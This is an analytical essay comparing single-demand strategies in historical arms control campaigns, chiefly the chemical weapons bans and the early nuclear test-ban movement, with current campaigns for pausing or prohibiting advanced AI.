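# Single demands in arms control campaigns and what they teach AI advocacy

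## What a campaign chooses when it chooses a demand

Groups that want governments to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether they should all ask for the same thing. Some want to unite behind one demand, usually a ban or a pause on the most advanced systems. Others prefer a platform that also covers jobs, surveillance, electricity bills and the safety of children. People on both sides seek guidance from arms control, the effort since the late nineteenth century to limit or abolish weapons by international agreement.

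AI campaigners draw on different precedents. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, recommends the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s as a model. The American advocacy group Irreplaceable took both the slogan and the precedent for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, called for 20 October 2026, from that movement. PauseAI, an international campaign for a halt to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals in its *Theory of Change*. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of the world's nations have ratified. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, scorns the choice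 of the freeze as a model and repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of it as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

These older campaigns asked for very different things, so a lesson from one of them may not hold for another.

### One request or several

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, written for PauseAI, da Rui and Fournes distinguish the organisation's goal of preventing catastrophe from its public request for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty. They would back a better means if somebody found one, but they think a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" because people cannot rally behind a hedged portfolio of policies.

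*Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead prioritizes the size of the coalition. People who fear superintelligence disagree about AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars and AI in schools. The page argues that the coalition will not survive if they must settle these disagreements before working together. It cites the Cold War as a precedent. East and West saw each other as terrible threats, but both treated nuclear annihilation as a different kind of threat. This allowed them to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on non-proliferation.

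This worry is reasonable. Suppose that 80 per cent of possible supporters accept any given demand, and that their opinions on each demand are independent. A campaign with one demand keeps 80 per cent of them, while a campaign that requires supporters to endorse all five of its demands keeps 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a supporter has to endorse every demand. A nurses' union might join for one demand and put up with the rest, in which case each extra demand brings people in. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* relies on similar reasoning. In 2027 the group intends to bring labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations together to write a shared federal agenda. Even a group with one demand attracts people with different concerns. In the comments under da Rui and Fournes's post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half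 of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances around AI.

Opinions are also not independent, because they cluster by political camp. In October 2026 a conservative-led group, Humans First, published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Progressive groups put their own demands to candidates the same month (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Each list may hold its own side together quite well, but visa restrictions would probably lose much of the other side. The dispute therefore depends on whether members who dislike a demand tolerate it or leave, which past campaigns can help to answer.

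### Four ways in which demands differ

A demand is a campaign's request that governments change the law or what the state does. A single demand is one that every group in a coalition agrees to make, though the groups may keep other demands of their own. Irreplaceable, for example, listed eighteen partner organisations behind "Freeze AI Now", while its own platform has three parts: a say, a stake and a slowdown.

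Demands vary on four measures:

- Number of asks: how many separate requests a campaign makes at once.
- Scope: the range of weapons or systems that a demand covers.
- Strictness: whether the demand allows exceptions, delays or conditions.
- Depth: which acts the demand would forbid, out of use, testing, production, possession and research.

Campaigners often praise a demand as "narrow" without saying in what respect. The nuclear freeze was a single demand, but it covered all nuclear weapons and the vehicles that deliver them. The landmine ban covered only anti-personnel mines but allowed no exceptions. Someone who took "keep it narrow" as the lesson of both campaigns could use it to justify almost any demand.

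The measures also vary independently in less obvious ways. Randall Forsberg, the defence analyst who wrote the freeze proposal, believed that a wide scope made a request easier to explain. Lovely recounts that she thought most of the public avoided single-weapon campaigns because of the technical arguments they involved. Strictness and depth are easy to confuse, since both make a ban sound total. A ban on use with no exceptions is strict but shallow, because states may still build and store the weapon. A ban on possession is deep, but it is lenient if it gives every state fifteen years to comply.

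The words for stopping something also differ in ways that are easy to miss. A prohibition is a ban, either permanent or until stated conditions are met. A pause is a temporary stop. A freeze is a halt at the present level, which leaves what already exists in place. Two groups can each have a single demand and still want different things. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Superintelligent AI*, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI, whereas PauseAI's halt would also cover general-purpose systems well short of superintelligence.

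### What counts as a result

Policy success is a change in law or state behaviour, measured against what the campaign asked for. Much of the evidence is public. Anyone can compare a treaty's text with the campaign's published demand, count the states that joined, and check whether any of them is a possessor state, one that already holds the weapon. Changes in behaviour need separate evidence, such as the destruction of a government's stockpile in front of inspectors.

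If a campaign is judged only by how much of its demand it won, one that asks for very little can look like a complete success, while one that asks for abolition and gets deep cuts looks like a failure. The size of the change therefore matters too.

It is hard to establish that a campaign caused a change in policy. Irreplaceable's walkout page puts the rally of June 1982, when a million people filled Central Park, alongside the claim that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". Even if both happened in that order, the order alone does not show that the marchers moved the governments. Showing that would require records of what officials were worrying about, or a concession whose timing is hard to explain in any other way.

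Coalition cohesion is whether the groups in a campaign keep to the same demand over time. Size is a poor guide to it. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests has roughly doubled every seven months, which is good evidence of growth but doesn't show whether the protesters want the same thing. Da Rui and Fournes use a list by Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, of what makes political leaders take notice of a movement: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Cohesion is closest to unity, which a movement can lack even when it has plenty of the other three.

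Signatures on a joint statement are also weak evidence, because signing is so easy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Soares signed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence although he would have written a different one. ControlAI and PauseAI each have their own demand, yet both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Better evidence is whether the same groups' demands change over a few years, whether any of them start rival petitions, and above all how they respond when a government offers half of what they wanted.

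Backlash is organised opposition, or a hostile change of policy, that a campaign provokes. A lobby that forms to defeat the demand counts, and so does a government that speeds up a weapons programme in response. A disparaging column such as Rothman's does not count on its own. It is hard to tell which opposition a campaign provoked, since some would have come anyway. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* uses SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024 that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, to question whether moderation reduces opposition at all. Industry fought even that modest measure, and it never became law. One bill cannot settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that opposition grows with the size of the demand.

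A campaign can also be co-opted, an outcome between success and backlash in which opponents adopt its language for a weaker measure. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post, passing on an argument from a group chat, imagined AI companies setting up a sham body for self-regulation, winning it a seat on the panel that decides which research may continue, and then exempting their own work. The commenter compared this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the American public from the railroads but which, on this account, the railroads may have used to suppress competition. PauseAI's side replied that a clear ask is "tamper-evident". That seems right in that one published demand at least lets people see that the substitute is weaker, though they may not be able to stop it.

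### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Campaigns against weapons usually want a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "convention" or "protocol" can be as binding as an agreement called a "treaty".

Governments negotiate a treaty's text, then fix its form and content by adopting it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that adoption usually requires the consent of the states taking part. At a conference convened to draw up the treaty, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

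States then sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that a state that signs has shown it is willing to continue the treaty-making process, and must in good faith refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to the obligations themselves later, when it ratifies. Many governments need their legislature's approval first; an American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The treaty enters into force once it meets the condition set in its text, often a certain number of ratifications, and states that did not sign can often join afterwards by accession. The number of signatures and the number of ratifications therefore measure different achievements, and campaigners tend to quote the larger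 one.

A reservation is a statement by which a state, when signing or joining a treaty, tries to exclude or change the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. If a treaty bans a weapon and a state ratifies it while reserving the right to use the weapon in retaliation, the ban becomes conditional for that state. Corten and Klein's *The Vienna Conventions on the Law of Treaties* reproduces the legal limits on reservations: a state may not make one that the treaty prohibits, one that is not on a treaty's list of permitted reservations, or one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A campaign that wants a strict ban has good reason to press for a clause forbidding all reservations.

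The forum where states negotiate also matters. In a forum that works by consensus, such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, any state can veto a text, so the most reluctant government can wait until the others weaken it or give up. A two-thirds vote removes the veto, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a government that loses the vote can stay out. Campaigners may then have to choose between a weak rule that possessor states accept and a strong one that they ignore.

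Treaty law also offers ways to split a large request into parts. An optional protocol lets willing states take on more than the rest. A framework treaty states general objectives, and later protocols add specific duties, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances did for a 1985 convention. PauseAI cites the ozone precedent, but its step-by-step development fits poorly with a demand to halt everything at once.

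### Limits and elimination

Specialists distinguish arms control from disarmament, though "arms control" in everyday use covers both. In the strict sense, arms control limits the number, placement, testing or use of a weapon that states keep, while disarmament eliminates the weapon. The freeze was an arms control proposal because it would have left existing arsenals in place. The landmine ban is a disarmament measure, but it covers only one weapon.

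On the four measures, disarmament and limits differ mainly in depth, but the choice between them also affects who objects. Disarmament takes away weapons that a state has paid for and that its generals may rely on. A limit may suit the same state well if its rival has to observe it too. Neither term fits a weapon that nobody has built. There is no stockpile to cap or destroy, so the ban has to cover research, testing or production. A prohibition on superintelligence would be this kind of ban.

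### The choice of campaigns

The evidence comes from campaigns on chemical weapons, nuclear testing, the nuclear freeze, landmines and small arms, and from efforts to stop blinding lasers and autonomous weapons before their use. We examine these campaigns partly because AI campaigners already cite several of them. They also differ on the four measures. Over about a century, states moved from banning the use of chemical weapons to banning their possession, so depth changed while the weapon stayed broadly the same. The small arms campaign pressed many demands at once, so it is the main check on any claim that a single demand works better.

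The selection leans towards famous campaigns. People remember the ones that won a treaty or drew a large crowd, while a campaign that fell apart after two years leaves few records. If most of the remembered campaigns had a simple demand, that could be because simple demands succeed, or only because they are easy to remember, and many forgotten failures may have had simple demands too. Advocates also favour successes when they choose precedents. Transformer's article cites only agreements that states managed to conclude. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, complains that the debate about such parallels is sometimes "too narrow or overly selective", and wants a wider search that would find irrelevant parallels as well as useful ones. Including small arms, a much less celebrated cause, reduces the bias a little, but that too was a large,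 documented international effort, and no case in the group represents small petitions that were ignored.

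## Chemical weapons: from a ban on use to a ban on possession, 1899–1997

A chemical weapon injures or kills through the toxicity of a chemical, such as chlorine, mustard gas or the nerve agent sarin. In 1899 some governments agreed not to fire gas shells at each other. In 1925 they extended the promise to any use of gas in war, and in 1993 they banned production and possession as well. This sequence makes chemical weapons a good case for studying whether a shallow demand leads to a deeper one or replaces it.

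### A ban on a weapon nobody had

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* applied only in wars between its parties, and it stopped applying if a non-party joined either side. No army had such a shell yet, and the political scientists Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, think the delegates agreed largely because they did not expect the ban to matter. Even so, two governments at the conference refused to sign (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025), and Britain gave notice of its accession only in August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, 1907).

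The declaration failed in the First World War. Roos (2021) describes early French and German attempts to use tear gas and other irritants. Then, on 22 April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in Belgium. A lawyer could have argued that a ban on projectiles did not cover cylinders. The other major armies soon used gas too. *The Future of Chemical Weapons*, in The New Atlantis, attributes roughly one million casualties to gas by the end of the war, about 90,000 of them fatal.

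On 8 February 1918, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) appealed to both sides to stop using poison gas. In its statement, *World War I* (1918), the ICRC complained that scientific progress had spread the suffering of war to whole populations. *The Chargé in Switzerland (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*, a diplomatic telegram of the same month, relays a private plea from the committee's two leaders to President Woodrow Wilson. They wanted the Allies to accept the appeal at once, on condition that the Central Powers did the same. They expected Germany and its partners to refuse, but thought the Allies would still win "an immense moral victory".

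The Allies were not interested. In Hansard (1918), the record of the British parliament, the foreign office minister Lord Robert Cecil promised only to consult Britain's allies. When another member urged him to keep Britain using gas for as long as its enemies did, Cecil answered that this was "entirely a military question". In *The Minister in Switzerland (Stovall) to the Secretary of State*, the American minister summarised a French draft reply that blamed Germany for starting gas warfare. The armies went on using gas until the armistice.

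The appeal also had little organised support. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological warfare, frontline soldiers by 1918 regarded gas as one nuisance among many, along with rats and shelling. A few individuals and a group of eminent scientists protested against gas, while the emerging peace movements mostly opposed the war as a whole.

### From an export ban to a ban on use

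The peace treaties forbade Germany and its allies to make or import poison gas, but the victors kept their own programmes. In 1920 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, asked its military advisers about gas. They answered that gas was cruel but no more so than other common methods of warfare, provided armies used it only against combatants. They also said that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question.

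At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, experts from five powers also wanted to forbid gas only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation overrode them, and it had the public's support. The New York Review of Books mentions a 1922 poll that found Americans almost unanimously in favor of a ban. The resulting treaty prohibited all use of gas in war between its parties, but it never took effect because it needed French ratification and France objected to its rules on submarines. The gas ban failed because the negotiators had attached it to a second demand, not because anyone had defeated it on its merits.

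Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation to a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in May 1925, proposed a different measure, a ban on exporting poisonous gases. As Zanders shows in his book chapter, this seemingly modest proposal quickly ran into trouble. Many war gases were also ordinary industrial chemicals, and delegates found no way to tell a shipment for a factory from a shipment for an army. States without a chemical industry objected that they would have no means of retaliating, while their better-equipped neighbours could keep producing gas at home.

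The delegates concluded that an export ban had little value unless states also gave up using gas. They took the wording on gas from the Washington treaty, left out the provisions on submarines, and put it in a separate agreement, now known as the Geneva Protocol. A ban on use placed the same obligation on every state. The export ban was more limited but harder to agree on, because it would have burdened some states much more than others.

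Poland's General Kazimierz Sosnkowski also persuaded the conference to include "bacteriological methods of warfare". Burton had no instructions on germs but accepted immediately, and nobody objected. Agreement was probably easier because no government at the conference was being asked to give up an established weapon.

People who wanted to keep gas unintentionally created much of the pressure to ban it. Price and Tannenwald describe how the chemical industry and the gas warfare lobby in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks to win tariffs and save the chemical warfare departments from closure. Opponents of gas used the same predictions to argue for a ban. Cecil, who had called gas a military question in 1918, joined these opponents and spent the early 1920s pressing the League to act against it.

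### How the Protocol became a ban on first use

The Protocol does not ban developing, making or storing gas. Its parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract in which, if one party breaks it, the others are no longer bound toward that party. Many governments made this explicit in reservations. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the agreement, Britain, France and the Soviet Union were among those that declared the Protocol would cease to bind them if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, used gas first.

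Suppose that states A and B have both joined with such a reservation. Neither may use gas first against the other, but A may use it against B if B's ally has used gas, even if B itself has not, or if B attacks with gas. A has no obligation under the Protocol to state C, which never joined. Each government therefore has a reason to keep a stockpile and can cite the other's stockpile as justification. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, calls the resulting arrangement a no-first-use agreement.

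On the four measures, the Protocol was wide in scope, since it covered all gases and germs, but it was shallow, and the reservations made it conditional. France did not withdraw its reservations until 1996, and Russia did not withdraw its own until 2001.

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 despite having ratified the Protocol, but the main belligerents of the Second World War mostly refrained from using it against each other. President Franklin Roosevelt announced in 1943 that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first, although the country had never ratified the Protocol.

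### Defeat in the Senate, 1926

American ratification had seemed a formality. In 1922 the Senate had approved the Washington treaty by 72 votes to none, seven weeks after the signing. But it did not debate the Protocol until December 1926, almost eighteen months after the signing in June 1925, which gave opponents time to organise.

The Chemical Warfare Service, a US Army branch created during the war, had the most to lose. Its head, General Amos Fries, had already run a public relations campaign to save it from being disbanded. According to *How Did the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom Campaign against Chemical Warfare* (Sobek 2001), he called gas both the most powerful and the most humane method of warfare ever invented. The chemical industry, which wanted to keep its federal subsidies, worked with him, as did the American Chemical Society, the chemists' professional body.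 At least 500 of the society's members had served in the Service during the war. The society lobbied every senator, and a thousand of its members, meeting in Los Angeles, resolved that the ban was a menace to humanity and national safety.

Veterans also opposed the treaty, and about a dozen of their organisations sent petitions. The newspaper report *Poison Gas* recorded that November that members of the largest, the American Legion, had asked President Calvin Coolidge to withdraw his support. The veterans argued mainly that gas killed a smaller share of its casualties than shells did, that nations would break the treaty anyway, and that the country should not restrict how it could fight a war.

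The Service also argued, more shrewdly, that Congress would not pay to prepare for a kind of warfare the country had renounced. The Protocol did not restrict stockpiles or research, but that did not reassure the people who ran the programme, because they expected a ban on use to deprive it of money.

Only Senator William Borah argued for ratification on the first day. After three days of debate, the administration saw that it would not reach the two-thirds majority it needed and gave up without a vote.

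The women's peace movement opposed chemical weapons, but not as a single demand. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) grew out of a congress at The Hague in 1915, and in 1924 its members set up an international committee against scientific warfare. Sobek finds that WILPF generally thought it futile to campaign against gas alone, because this did not address the larger question of complete disarmament. Instead, it used the fear of gas to recruit people for that larger cause. WILPF circulated a declaration for scientists that put protest "against all war in principle" first. In *Letter from Dorothy Detzer to Charles Parsons, 19 March 1925*, the secretary of WILPF's American section asked for a signature against the misuse of science for war. Parsons was secretary of the American Chemical Society, which was soon lobbying against the Protocol.

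WILPF eventually made the narrow request in *Can We Outlaw Poison Gas?* (1927), a pamphlet from its American section that told readers to write to their senators for ratification. The Senate debate was already over when it appeared. The pamphlet argued that gas was useful only for attack, so giving it up would not weaken the country's self-defence. It quoted a founder of the American Legion who believed that 90 per cent of the Legion's ordinary members would support the treaty. It also said that 44 nations had accepted the Protocol, but that was the number of delegations at the conference, and Zanders counts 26 with authority to sign before it closed.

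A more focused campaign might have won, but the government also made serious mistakes. It failed to enlist the War Department and the Navy, which were both inclined to support the treaty, and Coolidge left the Protocol out of his annual message to Congress that same week. Most Americans disliked gas, but few disliked it enough to pressure a senator. The opponents were fewer, but they had jobs, budgets and professional pride at stake. The backlash kept the United States out of the treaty for almost fifty years, though every other great power except Japan ratified it before the Second World War.

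### Splitting off biological weapons, 1968–1972

Diplomats had treated chemical and biological weapons together since Sosnkowski's speech. In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a treaty on biological weapons first. Armies held large stocks of chemical weapons, had used them and wanted them as a deterrent. Biological weapons were slow, hard to control and almost untried in battle, so governments would find them easier to give up. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states opposed the proposal at first. They feared that a separate biological treaty would weaken the Protocol and remove the pressure to deal with chemical weapons.

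Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been lobbying in Washington for several years. He testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1969, and in August he suggested that the League of Women Voters take up ratification of the Geneva Protocol. He also had access to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who was now President Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson argued that germ weapons added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons, and that poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. This argument appealed to national interest, so people could accept it without being committed to disarmament in general.

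On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological warfare altogether. He also reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, and promised to send the Protocol back to the Senate. In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. It is hard to say how much Meselson influenced these decisions. The Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, had also asked for a review of the programme, and the government was under heavy criticism over Vietnam.

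The Soviet Union dropped its objection to the split in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, which goes much further than the Protocol. But it has no inspectors, and a state that suspects a violation can only complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in the world, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

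The critics of the split were also partly right. The 1972 convention committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and those talks took another two decades. But negotiating over biological and chemical weapons together might not have been any quicker. A chemical treaty needed inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow did not seriously consider until the late 1980s, so a joint treaty could have left both kinds of weapon without a ban on possession until then.

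### The dispute over tear gas and herbicides

American forces used tear gas and chemical herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1966 Hungary told the UN General Assembly that the Protocol forbade both. The United States replied that the Protocol did not cover non-toxic gases or herbicides. Sweden's ambassador, Alva Myrdal, warned that permitting non-lethal chemicals in war could lead to escalation. In December 1969 the Assembly endorsed Hungary's broad reading by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against. Britain had said in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas, but in 1970 it decided that the newer agent CS was harmless enough to fall outside it.

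When Nixon resubmitted the Protocol in August 1970, he kept the narrow reading. This time the resistance in the Senate came from those who wanted a stricter commitment. The Foreign Relations Committee, under J. William Fulbright, chose to delay ratification rather than accept exceptions, and it held back the Biological Weapons Convention as well. The American Chemical Society had changed sides and voted in September 1970 to support ratification. The chemist Charles C. Price (1974) reported in a letter that the society had urged President Gerald Ford to reconsider Nixon's proposed reservation.

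Ford ended the deadlock in December 1974 by keeping his administration's interpretation of the treaty but renouncing, as a matter of national policy, the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. He also renounced the first use of tear gas, except in defensive situations to save lives, such as rescuing downed aircrew. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously within days, and Ford ratified them in January 1975.

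Fulbright's committee had delayed ratification by more than three years to get a promise that a later president could legally withdraw. The administration's witness, Fred Iklé, conceded this but told the senators that withdrawing the promise would have extremely grave political repercussions. On balance, the committee probably gained something by waiting, because the military lost most of the uses it had defended in 1970.

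### A ban on possession

Iraq's extensive use of gas against Iran in the 1980s showed that the Protocol could do little to stop a determined violator. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and condemned the use of chemical weapons. The end of the Cold War then made intrusive inspection acceptable to both superpowers. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and obliges members to destroy their stocks. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to do what it forbids, so they no longer have the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The convention also prohibits reservations to its articles, as does the 1997 landmine treaty.

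Burton's export ban had failed because the same substance may be a weapon or an industrial product, and the negotiators still had to deal with this problem. They adopted the general purpose criterion, which counts any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but a chemical weapon in a bomb. A company that held tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient with no commercial use for it would fail the test on quantity alone. Zanders traces the idea to the League committees that took up the technical questions left over from 1925.

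The convention's lists of chemicals determine what members must declare and what inspectors check, but they do not limit the ban, which also covers newly invented poisons. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, were on no list until 2020, yet using them as weapons was illegal from the day the convention took effect. But inspectors can measure a substance more easily than an intention, so enforcing a ban based on purpose depends heavily on records, site visits and plausible explanations. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence would face the same choice between listing systems and describing what makes them dangerous.

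The convention also settled most of the argument about tear gas by allowing police to use it but banning its use as a method of warfare. Herbicides appear only in the preamble.

The chemical industry supported the convention, which it was in a position to wreck because inspectors needed access to private factories. In 1926 it had helped block American ratification of the Geneva Protocol. By the 1980s, however, companies earned little from chemical weapons, and the discovery that Western firms had sold ingredients to Iraq had embarrassed the whole industry. Industry representatives advised the negotiators on how to protect trade secrets, plants hosted trial inspections, and companies from many countries backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that don't join, so American firms stood to lose exports if the Senate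 rejected it. The main American trade association lobbied for ratification, and the Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

The convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. States with chemical weapons took much longer to destroy them than they had promised. The original deadline was 2007, extendable to 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared weapon in the world on 7 July 2023. We Are The Mighty, an American military news site, reported that it was an M55 rocket. By then, members had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under international supervision, an unusually complete result for a disarmament treaty.

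"Declared" is an important qualification. Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, later blamed Syria's air force for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Novichok agents poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in Russia in 2020. Western governments held Russia responsible, which Moscow denied. In 2024 and 2025 the organisation confirmed that samples from the front line in Ukraine contained the tear gas CS, and the United States accused both Russia and Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in war, which both governments denied.

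The ban on use did not block the later ban on possession, but it was not enough on its own. Zanders thinks the ban on use laid the foundations, and the later treaties do build on its language. But the two bans came 68 years apart, and for most of that time the Protocol's reservations gave governments a respectable reason to keep stockpiles. The ban on possession also required a war in which a state used gas on a large scale, a change in Soviet policy and an industry that had lost interest in the weapon.

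### Taboo or poor weapon?

If armies gave up gas because it was of little use to them, campaigners deserve little of the credit. The historian Bret Devereaux (2020), in *Collections*, observes that the few states that still use gas do not have first-rate militaries. Masks and suits protect trained troops well, so an equal weight of high explosive usually does more damage. Ethiopian soldiers in the 1930s and Syrian civilians in the 2010s had little or no such protection. On this view, strong armies abandoned gas because they had more effective weapons, and the treaties confirmed a decision the generals had already made.

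Richard Price gives a different explanation in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), summarised in *The World's Red Line* (2013). He regards the rejection of gas as a political achievement that depended a good deal on luck. Because the Hague declaration had outlawed gas shells before anyone possessed them, gas was controversial from the start, even against soldiers, whereas shells and bombs caused outrage only when armies aimed them at civilians. Each later ban could then be presented as a reaffirmation of the one before. Long periods without gas warfare kept the weapon strange and frightening, and after 1945 politicians could say that even Hitler had not used it on the battlefield.

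Price argues that soldiers saw some military value in gas. During the Second World War the American general Alden Waitt called it "the most promising of all weapons" against Japanese troops in caves. The United States did not use it, even though Japan could not have retaliated effectively. Fear of retaliation cannot explain this decision or the absence of gas from several later wars against opponents who had none. Price thinks that most weapons improve as armies practise with them, and that the stigma against gas interrupted this process.

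The two accounts partly agree. Price and Tannenwald accept that armies in the Second World War were unprepared to use gas, but they argue that legal and moral objections were one cause. The Chemical Warfare Service had predicted in 1926 that such objections would have this effect. Its budget fell from an average of about $1.2 million a year to $800,000 in 1934. But the United States had not ratified the Protocol, and the Depression was straining most budgets by then, so the cut is weak evidence for Price's argument.

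The low-utility view explains the behaviour of violators less well. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and after the 2013 attack in Syria both sides denied having used it, which Price took as a sign that the attack had strengthened the taboo. Governments would have little reason to hide their use of a weapon that was merely inefficient. Gas was more likely useful enough to tempt some armies but not useful enough for strong ones to accept serious political damage for it, and the treaties probably increased that damage. The largest possessors also had nuclear weapons by the time they agreed to destroy their gas, so their example is poor evidence of what states will do about a weapon for which they see no substitute.

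## The campaign against nuclear testing, 1954–1963

Campaigners against nuclear testing wanted governments to stop testing nuclear weapons, but not necessarily to give them up. On the four measures, this was a single demand with wide scope and little depth. Activists settled on it after a much deeper demand had failed.

### The atomic scientists, 1945–1946

In the autumn of 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run American atomic research. Scientists who had built the bomb went to Washington to oppose the bill. They briefed senators and journalists and supported a rival bill for a civilian commission. President Harry Truman signed the rival bill as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The act put civilians in charge but imposed strict secrecy, and the new commission went on making bombs.

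Many of the same scientists also wanted international control of atomic energy. Some of them formed the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in 1946, which The Wilson Quarterly describes as an attempt to alert the American public to an unprecedented crisis. That year a State Department committee proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June. He added two conditions: no state could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and refused to lose its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland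 abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

The scientists therefore won civilian control, their limited demand, but failed to get international control, which was far more sweeping. The demands also differed in whose agreement they needed. Congress and the president could establish civilian control themselves, but international control required a deal between the United States, which had the bomb, and the Soviet Union, which was racing to build it. A smaller international demand might have failed in 1946 too.

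### From disarmament to fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. The historian Paul Boyer records in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that the test series spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of ocean and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site. A month after the explosion, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

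Fallout then began to appear much closer to American voters' homes. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90 showed up in wheat and milk. Strontium-90 behaves chemically like calcium, so cows that graze on contaminated grass pass it into their milk, and children who drink the milk store it in their growing bones and teeth. Researchers in St. Louis collected baby teeth to measure how much children had absorbed.

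A test ban was a more concrete demand than general disarmament. Disarmament talks had dragged on for years, and few people could follow them. A test happened on a particular date, and its fallout got into people's food. Ending tests also didn't require any government to give up a weapon it already had. *Nuclear Protest Movements* reports that in 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling released a petition for a test ban treaty signed by 11,000 scientists from 49 nations, including 2,875 Americans.

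The main American organisation was SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy. Scott (2024), in *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)*, traces it to an April 1957 meeting of pacifists and other activists in Philadelphia, led by the magazine editor Norman Cousins. Its best-known advertisement showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl, above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". Women Strike for Peace, founded in 1961, also appealed to people as parents and organised pickets, petitions and lobbying.

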